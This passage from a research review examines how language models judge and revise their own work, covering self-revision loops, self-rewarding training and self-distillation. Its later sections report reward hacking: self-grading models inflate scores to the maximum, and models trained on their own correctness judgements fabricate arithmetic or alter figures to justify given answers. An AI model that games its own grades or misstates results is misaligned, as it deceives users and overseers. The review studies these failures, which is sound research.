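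When the model solved the problem again with the answer hidden, it still repeated the same or a compatible error in 79% of cases. A narrower check worked better. The model reported one visible detail that would settle which of two candidate answers was right, without seeing either answer. This caught 24% of the wrongly accepted answers and overturned 12% of the rightly accepted ones. The weights were the same throughout, so a judge can gain some independence by doing a different and easier task. Medical images may be an unusually hard case, because the model accepted wrong answers about them 22 to 34 percentage points more often than on general image questions.

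Evidence from text is more mixed. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three leading models check mathematical solutions step by step. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own work, but GPT-5 found errors in its own work more reliably than in Gemini's. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that self-checks gave a fairly robust signal on one science benchmark, but results on a test of common misconceptions varied between model families.

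In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), one role defended an answer to a graduate-level science question while another challenged it. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both roles in a single call, it accepted every answer unless the prompt required at least one challenge. With that requirement, accepted answers were 14 points more accurate than the rest. The difference was 29 points when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was the challenger in a separate call. Because both the challenger and the number of calls changed, shared weights may not explain the whole gap between the two results. A separate challenger can also fail, as Haiku did on a harder exam, where the answers it accepted were 7 points less accurate than the others, apparently because it lacked the knowledge to challenge them.

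Repeating a check helps only if the judge's errors are at least partly independent. The judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones could be required to accept an answer three times in a row. If its verdicts are independent, 98% of the answers that pass are right. If it accepts the same right and wrong answers every time, the figure stays at 82% however many times it checks. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models the cases in between by giving each wrong answer its own probability of acceptance. Wrong answers with a probability near 1 survive almost any number of checks.

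Different judges should share fewer of these blind spots. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared judges from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and found that their mistakes overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that stronger models make errors that are harder to catch, so a judge's measured reliability can become out of date as the model it judges improves, even if the judge itself has not changed.

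The direct way to estimate a judge's reliability is to compare some of its verdicts with known answers. The sample must contain the author's own mistakes, as *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* points out, because a judge may easily catch invented errors and still miss the ones this author tends to make. Song and colleagues note that a small labelled set could make even a misleading judge useful, by showing that its scores should be reversed. Those labels come from outside the model, so the loop is no longer closed.

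## Experiments in which a model criticises and revises its own work

Experiments on self-revision usually combine three elements: the model's critique of its first answer, another attempt, and a method for choosing which answers to redo. Any of the three could raise the score. If the choice relies on an answer key, the model receives outside information, and the improvement may come more from the key than from the critique.

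The best-known early experiments kept the model's weights fixed and changed only its input. Later experiments trained the model on the results of its revisions.

### Reflexion and Self-Refine

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) uses a loop with three roles. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a self-reflector reads both the attempt and the score and writes advice for next time. The program stores the advice, resets the task and calls the actor again with the advice in its prompt. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt. Because prompts had to be short in 2023, the program kept only the last one to three pieces of advice.

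In one household task, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug, looked for the lamp in the wrong place and failed. It then wrote a reflection noting that the lamp was on desk 1, and its second attempt succeeded. The lamp's location came from the simulated house, and the reflection made it available to the agent on the next attempt.

What counted as a failure varied between experiments.

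| Task | What decided that an attempt had failed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | A hand-written rule that caught repeated actions and attempts of more than 30 actions, or a language model | 130 of 134 tasks solved when the rule decided |
| Questions about Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA) | Exact match with the correct answer | GPT-4 rose from 68% to 80% when given the relevant text |
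| Python functions (HumanEval) | Up to six tests, which the model wrote and an interpreter ran | 80% rose to 91% |
| Python functions (MBPP) | The same | 80% fell to 77% |

The two programming results differ because the model wrote better tests for HumanEval than for MBPP. Of the solutions that passed all the model's tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP. Of the solutions that failed the tests, 40% were correct on HumanEval and 59% on MBPP.

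Shinn and colleagues then removed parts of the loop on 50 hard problems in the Rust language. A single attempt solved 60% of them, and the full loop solved 68%. The loop solved 60% with tests but no written reflection, and 52% with reflection but no tests, because without tests the model kept editing code that already worked. This suggests that reflection and tests were useful only together, but each difference of 8 points is only four problems.

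*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses one model with three prompts, and no separate evaluator, to draft, critique and revise for at most four rounds. The prompts include examples of specific feedback, such as advice to replace a slow loop with a formula. The process stops early only if the model's own feedback indicates that the draft needs no more work.

The gains were large on tasks with many acceptable answers. Evaluators preferred GPT-4's refined dialogue replies to its first replies 74.6% of the time. When it had to write a sentence containing 20 to 30 given concepts, its score rose from 15% to 45%. On school mathematics, its score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on these problems was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain exceeded 5 points.

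Madaan and colleagues also tested rewriting without feedback. On inventing acronyms, GPT-3.5 scored 41.6 with one attempt, 48.0 after rewriting without feedback, and 56.4 after rewriting with specific feedback. Rewriting without feedback produced a little under half of the gain seen with specific feedback.

### Taking away the answer key

In the HotpotQA experiment, Reflexion retried only the questions that the answer key had marked wrong, so a revision could never replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of this protection by comparing revision guided by an answer key with "intrinsic self-correction", in which the model itself decides whether to keep its answer.

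| Model and test | First answer | Revision with the key | Two rounds of revision without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, everyday reasoning (CommonSenseQA) | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, everyday reasoning | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The second row shows how much the key reveals. Each CommonSenseQA question has five options. If a program started at 75.8% and tried two of the other four options at random whenever the key marked an answer wrong, it would fix half its errors. It would reach 87.9% without any reflection, close to GPT-3.5's 89.7%.

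When models reviewed their own answers without the answer key, accuracy fell for all four models tested, including GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2. Rewording the review prompt did not prevent this. Accuracy dropped steeply on CommonSenseQA, which Huang and colleagues attribute to wrong options that sound relevant, because asking the model to reconsider pushes it towards one of them.

Another objection to earlier results is that revision uses several model calls, so it should be compared with other ways of using those calls. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model read and criticise one another's answers. On school mathematics problems, debate using nine responses reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

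The other objection is that, in Self-Refine's sentence-writing task, the feedback prompt described the requirements more fully than the first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements into the first prompt, the score for a single attempt rose from 53.0 to 81.8. Revising those answers lowered the score to 75.1. Some of the apparent self-correction therefore came from giving the model clearer instructions at the second attempt.

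### Later tests of unaided revision

Whether revision pays depends partly on how good the first answers are. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models and split each change in accuracy into repairs and damage. If $a$ is the initial accuracy, $R$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and $H$ the share of right answers that it spoils, then

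$$\Delta = (1-a)\,R - a\,H.$$

Revision improves accuracy only when the model's initial accuracy, $a$, is below $R/(R+H)$, where $R$ is the share of wrong answers it corrects and $H$ is the share of right answers it spoils. When Llama-3.1-70B answered yes-or-no questions about short passages, it corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 5.4% of its right ones, so the break-even accuracy was 87%. The model started at 89%, so revising lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point, even though it was more than six times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

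Strong reasoning models also have limited room to gain from revision, because they start with few errors to correct and many right answers that they could change to wrong ones. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a model trained to reason at length before answering, first got 1,220 of 1,319 school mathematics problems right. When it revised its answers, it corrected 27 of its 99 errors but made 31 right answers wrong. But about half of its reasoning traces had reached a length limit, so the result may not hold for a model that can finish its reasoning.

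Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on the yes-or-no questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about causes. Llama-3.1-8B made the largest gain on mathematics, rising 25.5 points from 17.4%. That starting score is very low for this model, so the test set-up may explain part of the gain. Zhang also found that more forceful instructions to reconsider did more harm than neutral ones.

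How much revision helps also depends on the type of task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models logic problems that required finding true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. Finding a solution can be hard, but the model can check one by reading the formula clause by clause. Revision raised accuracy from 34.6% to 65.0% for Mistral Large, from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. At most 2.1% of the problems went from right to wrong.

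The same revision helped little where answers were harder to check. On a multiple-choice reasoning test, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed a wrong answer to the right one on 12.75% of questions and a right answer to a wrong one on 13.25%. Across the test's subtasks, gains were larger where other language models had rated the answers easier to check. In the word game Codenames, the model replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

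This is good evidence against a general rule that models cannot correct themselves. It does not show that the critique caused the gains, because Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with independent attempts that used the same amount of compute. On the logic problems, a longer first attempt might have done as well.

Self-revision has worked less well on open-ended tasks. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems, including law essays and university entrance questions. GPT-4.1 marked each answer against a checklist of about ten items. Over five rounds of unaided revision, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 percentage points to reach 31.3%, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When each new prompt listed the checklist items that the last answer had missed, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points to reach 98.4%.

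The models could make corrections once they were told what to correct. But the list also revealed part of the marking scheme, which even a good critic might not be able to infer from the question. Lee and colleagues therefore measured both how far the models failed to notice mistakes and how far they lacked information about what the examiner wanted.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark, found that adding correction steps improved DeepSeek-V3's results only marginally. The likely reason it gives is that such models already check their work while answering, which is also Lu and colleagues' explanation.

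A model may also miss an error because the error is its own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same mistake either into the user's message or into the model's own partly written answer. The blind spot is the relative drop in the correction rate from the first case to the second. If a model corrects 80% of errors in the user's message and 28% in its own text, the blind spot is $1 - 28/80 = 65\%$. The average over 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

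Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, with no new information and no training. Tsui attributes the blind spot to the fact that ordinary training conversations rarely contain words that signal a correction, while examples written by reasoning models contain many. Tests with inserted errors overstate the practical benefit. When Tsui showed models their own real mistakes as if a user had written them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Models seem to miss most of their natural errors even when the errors are attributed to someone else, which fits the earlier evidence that a judge with the author's weights shares many of the author's mistakes.

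### One model as author and judge

When a task has no answer key, a model's scores for its own work can rise without the work improving. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) compared such scores with human judgement in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They had a model revise each of 23 human-written college application essays five times. The same model gave written feedback and scores from 1 to 10 when prompted as a judge, and rewrote the essay when prompted as an author. GPT-3.5 played both roles in one set of runs and GPT-4 in another.

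The author and judge roles had the same marking guide, which covered grammar, depth, detail and style. The researchers let each role see either one or three previous rounds of the conversation. The four combinations produced 92 sequences of essays per model.

Twenty-three annotators with a background in the humanities marked the essays using the same guide. Three people marked each essay, and nobody saw two versions from the same sequence. As a further control, the same model acted as an offline judge, marking a single essay without the conversation.

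The GPT-3.5 judge and the human annotators gave the original essays similar marks. As editing went on, the judge's marks rose well above the annotators' marks, which fell in the last round. Both sets of marks kept rising for grammar, but on the other criteria the annotators' marks levelled off after one round or later declined. With GPT-4, the judge's marks were also too high, but the gap was smaller and the annotators' marks rose in the later rounds.

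The gap depended on shared context. It was clear when the author and judge were given the same number of previous rounds, and larger with three rounds each than with one. When they were given different numbers, it was not statistically significant. Longer context cannot explain this, because a pair given one and three rounds has more context in total than a pair given one each. But each setting had only 23 essay sequences, so a smaller gap may have gone undetected.

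### Reward hacking without a weight update

The judge's marks rose, but the essays did not improve. This is reward hacking, and it happened without any training, which is possible because the transcript changes what the model does. The prompt for each new draft contains the judge's earlier complaints and marks, so the author writes to satisfy that judge. The judge also reads a growing record of its own advice and the author's responses.

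Let $r(y,h)$ be the judge's mark for essay $y$ after conversation $h$, let $r(y,\varnothing)$ be the offline judge's mark, and let $u(y)$ be the human mark. The excess splits into two parts:

$$r(y,h) - u(y) = \big[r(y,h) - r(y,\varnothing)\big] + \big[r(y,\varnothing) - u(y)\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of the conversation on the judge. The second is the model's error when it reads the essay afresh.

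Pan and colleagues suggest that author and judge exploit the same misleading shortcuts because they are the same model. That would make GPT-3.5's offline marks much higher than the human ones. But the two stayed close, so most of the excess is the difference between the marks it gave within the shared conversation and those it gave offline. The shared conversation therefore seems to matter more here than the shared weights.

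The experiment does not show how much the author contributes. A judge might raise its marks simply because it reads that the essay was revised. Lengthening the conversation while keeping the essay the same would measure this, but none of the four settings does so. Since the inflation of marks depends on the transcript, calling the judge without the earlier conversation may guard against it with little extra compute. Using the inflated marks as rewards in training could make the effect permanent.

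### Training only the reflection

Another problem with shared weights is that training one role can change another that receives no gradient. Zhou, Du and Li (2024) found this in *Reflect-RL*, which combines reflection with reinforcement learning. Their main system uses a frozen model that learned to write reflections from GPT-4's examples, and a second model that learns to act. When they tried a single model for both roles and computed gradients only on the action tokens, this "greatly degraded the reflection ability".

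Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025), in *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, did the opposite and trained only the reflection. One of their tasks, Countdown, asks for an equation that reaches a target using each given number once. To make 76 from 4, 73, 4 and 23, the model could write $(4 \times 23 - 73) \times 4$. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The model attempts a problem, and a program checks the equation.
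2. If the attempt fails, the model writes a short explanation of what went wrong.
3. The model tries again with the explanation in its prompt, and the program checks the new equation.
4. If the retry succeeds, GRPO rewards the tokens of the explanation. The advantage of every other token is zero.

The weights are shared, but the reward comes from an external check. On the other task, where the model called software tools, the checker compared each call with a reference answer.

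| Model and task | Untrained, first try | Untrained, second try | Trained, first try | Trained, second try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 6.0% | 10.2% | 34.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Countdown | 31.7% | 38.0% | 41.6% | 50.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 2.2% | 4.6% | 8.8% | 17.8% |
| Qwen-2-7B, tool calls | 66.4% | 69.4% | 72.2% | 77.3% |

The trained Qwen-2-7B slightly outperformed the untrained 72-billion-parameter version, which reached 76.6% on its second try. Most surprisingly, first tries improved even though no answer token ever received a reward. Bensal and colleagues suggest that learning to reflect improves reasoning in general. A reflection can also contain part of a corrected solution, and rewarding it then trains the model to solve the problem. The trained models were compared with untrained ones, so the results do not show whether rewarding the answers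 directly would have worked better.

The gain between the first and second tries also does not measure the value of reflection, because some retries succeed by luck. Accuracy cannot fall, since the program allows a second try only after a failure. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, an independent second try adds $p(1-p)$. For a set of problems with average accuracy $\bar p$, the gain from luck is at most $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, and less when some problems are much harder than others.

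For the trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B, this ceiling is 22.7 points, so blind retries could explain all of its 10.1-point gain. Only Llama-3.1-8B on Countdown exceeded its ceiling. The trained model gained 9.0 points, and blind retries could account for at most 8.0, so the reflection, or at least being told that the first attempt had failed, must have helped. A control group that retried without reflecting would show whether reflection helped in the other cases.

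### Training the model to do without the reflection

*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) included a control of this kind. In its method, the same model writes a first attempt, a reflection and a second attempt, and is trained on all three. The environment returns feedback and a reward after each attempt. The reflection receives the second attempt's reward, and the program stores successful reflections in memory for later tasks.

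A further step makes the correction available without a reflection. Let $x$ be the task, $y^{(2)}$ the second attempt and $r^{(2)}$ its reward. The trainer minimises

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(r^{(2)} > 0)\, \log \pi_\theta(y^{(2)} \mid x)\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the second attempt earned any reward and 0 otherwise. The model wrote $y^{(2)}$ after reading its reflection, but it now learns to write the same answer from the task alone. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's output. Here the two are the same model with different prompts.

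The tests were two grid puzzles and HotpotQA. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes to their targets, and in FrozenLake it crosses ice while avoiding holes. The model received no rules for either puzzle and had to discover them by acting. The baseline, plain GRPO, used ten rollouts per task. The new method used five first attempts and five second attempts per task, so the two used roughly equal computation.

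| Model and task | GRPO alone | Full method | Retry without a written reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Olmo-3-7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Olmo-3-7B, FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Olmo-3-7B, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The last column gives results for a model that saw its whole first attempt and a general instruction to do better, instead of a written reflection. The full method has the same retry, distillation and external reward, so comparing the two shows the effect of the reflection. Reflection helped in all six cases, by between 0.04 and 0.34.

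The differences between the last column and GRPO are less consistent. For Qwen3-4B on Sokoban, the retry and distillation account for 0.53 of the total gain of 0.81. On FrozenLake, the retry and distillation without reflection left the model well below the GRPO baseline. Both ablations in the study keep the distillation step, so they cannot separate the effect of retrying from the effect of imitating successful retries.

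Removing the memory had a smaller effect. Qwen3-4B's score fell by 0.08 on FrozenLake and did not change on the other two tasks. Olmo-3-7B did slightly better on Sokoban without it, perhaps because the memory had preserved some mistaken advice.

All these versions learn from the environment's reward. The results therefore show how well a model uses outside feedback, but not whether reflection would help without it.

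### Self-distillation from a richer prompt

Shi and colleagues train the unaided model on text that the better-informed model wrote. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) similarly treats the model that has read feedback as a teacher for the model that has not. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues instead train the unaided model on its own attempts, and report that this works substantially better.

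Suppose the model writes a program $y$ for task $x$, and an interpreter returns an error message $c$. The trainer puts the error message into the prompt and has the same model reread the program. At each token position $t$, this gives two probability distributions for the next token:

$$p_t = \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad q_t = \pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t}).$$

In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026), $p_t$ is the student and $q_t$ is the self-teacher, which differ only in their context. Training moves $p_t$ towards $q_t$. The bar on $\bar\theta$ means that the trainer holds the teacher's weights constant during an update. Some versions use a moving average of recent weights for the teacher.

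One common way to do so is to minimise the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's. For a token $y_t$ that the student wrote, the update then acts like reinforcement learning with the advantage

$$\log \frac{q_t(y_t)}{p_t(y_t)}.$$

If the student gives a faulty loop limit a probability of 0.7, and the teacher gives it 0.1 after reading the error message, the advantage is $\log(0.1/0.7) \approx -1.95$. The advantage is close to zero for tokens whose probability the message barely changes. GRPO would give every token in the failed program the same negative advantage.

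The teacher has more information than the student only if $c$ contains something new, such as an interpreter's error message or a correct solution. A reflection that the model writes from the transcript alone adds only extra computation. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) combines reflection with new information for tasks on which the model seldom succeeds. The teacher's prompt contains a reflection on the environment's feedback, accumulated advice and any stored solutions.

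*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that a better teacher does not guarantee a better student for a broad family of distance measures that includes the reverse divergence. Suppose a question has two right answers and one wrong one, and the student gives each a probability of one third, so it is right 67% of the time. After feedback, the teacher gives the first right answer 79%, the second 1% and the wrong answer 20%, so it is right 80% of the time.

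A small step on the reverse divergence nevertheless lowers the student's accuracy, to about 65% with one step size. The logarithm heavily penalises the second right answer because the teacher gives it almost no probability, and some of that answer's probability moves to the wrong answer. With a fixed teacher, further steps would eventually raise the student's accuracy to the teacher's. But a self-teacher changes with the student, and the paper proves that training can settle on a policy worse than the best available.

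The paper's remedy is to minimise the forward cross-entropy, which weights each answer by the teacher's probability instead of the student's. In the example, a small step of this kind raises accuracy. The general guarantee holds under local assumptions and only if the teacher is better than the student, but misleading feedback could make the teacher worse.

### Training a policy with its own guidance

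A model can also assess its progress during a task. In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a short assessment $z_t$ before each action. The assessment gives a reason and labels the progress so far as positive, neutral or negative. The model then chooses its action with the assessment in its prompt.

During training, the labels also become rewards of $+0.1$, $0$ and $-0.1$. The total reward for a rollout is

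$$R = R_{\text{env}} + \lambda \sum_t r(z_t),$$

where $R_{\text{env}}$ is usually 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. GRPO uses this total to train both the assessments and the actions, which share all their weights. The external check is still present, but a self-grade now stands beside it.

The coefficient $\lambda$ limits the influence of the self-grade. It is zero for the first 40 training steps, so only the environment's reward trains the model to write and use assessments. It rises to 1 by step 50, stays there until step 70 and returns to zero by step 80, so the last 20 of the 100 steps again use only the environment's reward.

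This arrangement can separate the effect of assessments as advice from their effect as reward. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, Qwen3-1.7B completed 32.0% of tasks after ordinary GRPO training. It completed 49.2% with written assessments but no reward for them, and 56.3% with the scheduled reward as well. Most of the gain therefore came from the written assessments. Without training, adding assessments raised success only from 4.7% to 5.4%, so the model had to learn to use them.

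The larger Qwen3-4B gained less in WebShop, rising from 71.9% to 77.3% with the advice alone and to 78.1% when the reward was added. On ALFWorld's household tasks, it rose from 86.7% to 91.4% with the advice and to 96.9% with both. The relative value of advice and reward thus varies with the model and the task.

The schedule matters because the model can earn the extra reward by labelling its own steps as positive. A WebShop rollout may last 15 steps, and 15 positive labels would add 1.5, more than the usual reward for success. In ALFWorld, where a rollout may last 50 steps, they could add 5. GRPO cancels this bonus if every rollout in a group receives the same amount, but not if some rollouts are longer or the model labels them more generously.

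Wang and colleagues also tested training without the precautions. When the full self-reward applied from the first training step, success in WebShop was 39.7%, almost ten points below the version that used assessments only as advice. When the reward stayed at full strength until the end, success was 53.2%, about three points below the result with the full schedule.

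## Training experiments in which the model's own grade is the reward

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the environment still rewarded success. Other researchers have replaced that reward with the model's own grade, so they can train on questions that have no answer key. But training can then raise the grade without improving the answers.

### From a judging prompt to a weight update

*Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation* (2023) introduced an early method of this kind, which the journal version, *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2026), describes in detail. The model answers a question, and a frozen copy of the original model is prompted to grade the answer. For reasoning tasks, the copy judges whether the answer is correct, and the reward is 1 for yes and 0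 for no. For summaries, it gives a score from 1 to 10. PPO then makes highly graded answers more probable.

Training FLAN-T5, a model with 780 million parameters, on its own grades raised its average accuracy on twelve reasoning tasks from 31.2% to 37.1%. Training it on the true answers instead raised accuracy to 43.9%, so the gain from self-grades was a little under half as large.

Pang and colleagues say the model improved because judging is easier than writing. In one test, the same model wrote sentences that had to include certain words, then judged whether they did so correctly. It wrote a correct sentence 27% of the time and judged correctly 42% of the time. These figures are not comparable, because a judge that rejected every sentence would have been right 73% of the time. A judge with 42% accuracy can still be useful, for example if it accepts all the good sentences and rejects 21%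 of the bad ones. The training results are therefore better evidence than this comparison.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) update the judge as well as the agent. Llama 2 70B writes four answers to each instruction and grades each answer three times. The grading prompt awards up to five points, starting with one for relevance and ending with one for an expert answer tailored to the question. A program averages each answer's grades and pairs the best answer with the worst. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) then raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. DPO uses only the order of the two answers, so grades of 4.7 and 4.3 have the same effect as grades of 5 and 1. The updated model writes and grades the answers for the next round.

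After two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo had risen from 9.9% to 20.4%, with GPT-4 as the judge, and its answers had more than doubled in length. Language-model judges tend to favour long answers, so length may explain part of the gain. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether reward hacking occurred.

The judge also improved, but mostly because of information from people. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 65.1% to 78.7% after training on example judgements that a program had selected because they matched human rankings. The two self-rewarded rounds added only three more points. Agreement also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, and was only 26.6% when a different prompt asked the original model to choose one of five quality levels.

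Later methods changed how the judge grades. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), the model judges single steps of a mathematical argument. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) includes a prompt for comparing two answers, with an instruction to ignore their order and length. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026), the reward is the probability that the judge will answer yes. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), the judge compares answers on one criterion at a time.

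| Method | What the judge supplies | How it becomes a training signal | The judge's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | Yes or no, or a score from 1 to 10 | The number is the reward | Frozen copy of the original model |
| Yuan and colleagues | A score out of 5 | The best and worst answers form a pair | Updated after each round |
| Africa and Ting | A grade from 0 to 1, written after the answer | The grade is the reward | The author's own, and training acts on the grade directly |
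| Rentschler and Roberts | The probability of saying yes | Its logarithm is the reward | The author's own in the main experiment |
| Motwani and colleagues | A preference between two answers | The share of comparisons won is the reward | Frozen copy of the original model |

### When the grade is part of the action

Africa and Ting prove that always awarding the top grade is optimal if the grade is the reward. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that an honest action earns at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$ on average. An agent that awards itself 1 at every step collects

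$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

which is the highest possible total. An agent that acts honestly once, and then does as well as possible, collects at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Both totals allow the same maximum, $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, for all the later steps, so one honest action costs the agent at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$, which is more than zero.

An answer with the top grade is optimal under this reward whether it is right or wrong, so the proof does not imply that the answers will get worse.

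They tested the prediction on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. The summaries' true score was ROUGE, which measures the overlap in wording with a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples, under one of three conditions:

- **Control:** The model writes only an answer, and the reward is its true score.
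- **Honest:** The model writes an answer and a grade. The reward is still the true score, and the grade has no effect on it.
- **Selfgrade:** The model writes both, and the grade is the reward.

When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the true score stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, the reward and the true score were both about 0.20. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average true score, reached about 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on film reviews.

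The honest condition shows how much of this inflation comes from the reward. It uses the same two prompts, but the reward for a given answer does not depend on the grade that follows, so training does not consistently push the grade up or down. Inflation was still about 0.55 on summaries, but near zero or negative on the other two tasks. Most of the inflation on summaries was therefore overconfidence that occurred without an incentive, and making the grade the reward added about 0.37. Some of that 0.37 may reflect worse summaries rather than higher grades, because only the honest condition rewarded good summaries.

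Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. This fits the proof, in which a high grade earns the same reward whether the answer is right or wrong.

In this experiment, the model can raise its reward just by writing a different number. A separately prompted judge is harder to exploit because, when training acts only on the answer, the model has to find wording that leads the judge to give a higher grade. The experiment shows what happens when the model can always give itself the top grade, but not how quickly a separate judge would fail.

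### Asking the model whether its answer is correct

Rentschler and Roberts tested such a judge on school mathematics. Qwen3-4B-Base writes a solution, and a program extracts the final answer. The same model then receives the problem, solution and extracted answer, followed by the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward is $\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model answers yes, so a probability of 0.9 gives a reward of about $-0.11$ and 0.5 gives about $-0.69$. The update does not train the model on its reply as judge, but the judge still changes because it shares weights with the solver.

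Across six trials, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% and stayed close to that of a run rewarded by the answer key. Using a frozen copy of the original model as the judge worked about as well as using a judge that changed during training. Since the method supplied no new facts about mathematics, the model must already have been able to solve most of the problems. Some of the early gain may have come from learning to present answers in the required form.

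A judge's question can also reward something that an answer key does not measure. In another experiment, each training problem came with its correct answer, but at test time the program inserted a random answer instead. The model trained with the answer key and the one trained with a judge that graded only correctness both often justified the inserted answer. In one example, a model correctly calculated a total of 366 downloads, then changed one month's figure from 126 to 300 to reach the inserted total of 540. Rentschler and Roberts trained another model with a judge that graded whether the solution led logically from the question to an answer. That model got over 80% of the problems right despite the inserted answers.

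The gains on ordinary problems did not last. When the original experiment ran for much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply. The solutions became repetitive and included claims such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". In one problem, a customer's order came to $15 and had to reach an $18 minimum, so the correct answer for how much more to spend was $3. The trained model gave 12 as the answer before doing any calculation, stated the order's total as $18, and then wrote $18 - 18 + 12 = 12$.

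### How errors become more convincing

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found no initial gain in accuracy when the model could not reason at length. Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics problems in a short format and got about 21% right. It judged its own answers, and DPO trained it to prefer the accepted ones. After two rounds, the share of answers the judge accepted had risen from 72% to 94%, while accuracy was 20%. In a control experiment, Zhou replaced the judge with an exact comparison to the answer key for training. The judge's acceptance rate did not become inflated, and accuracy rose by three points.

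The judge accepted 91% of wrong answers, up from 65%. The accepted ones were shorter than before, so longer text does not explain the increase. They were clearly laid out but contained arithmetic errors.

If $a$ is the author's accuracy, $F$ the share of wrong answers accepted and $M$ the share of right answers rejected, the difference between the pass rate and accuracy is

$$(1-a)F - aM \le 1-a.$$

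With an accuracy of 21%, the gap can be at most 79 points, and it reached 73.5. When the model could reason at length, its accuracy was 84% and the gap was 8.6 points, but the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training. The gap was smaller partly because the model gave fewer wrong answers, so it doesn't show that the judge was reliable.

Before training, the judge accepted about 96% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones. Keeping only the answers it accepted would have raised accuracy from 21% to about 28%, but training produced no improvement. One likely reason is that each DPO pair contains two answers to the same question, so training gains nothing from dropping questions the author cannot answer. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, the author could reason, so the judge probably had a right answer to reward more often.

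### Does a judge prefer its own writing?

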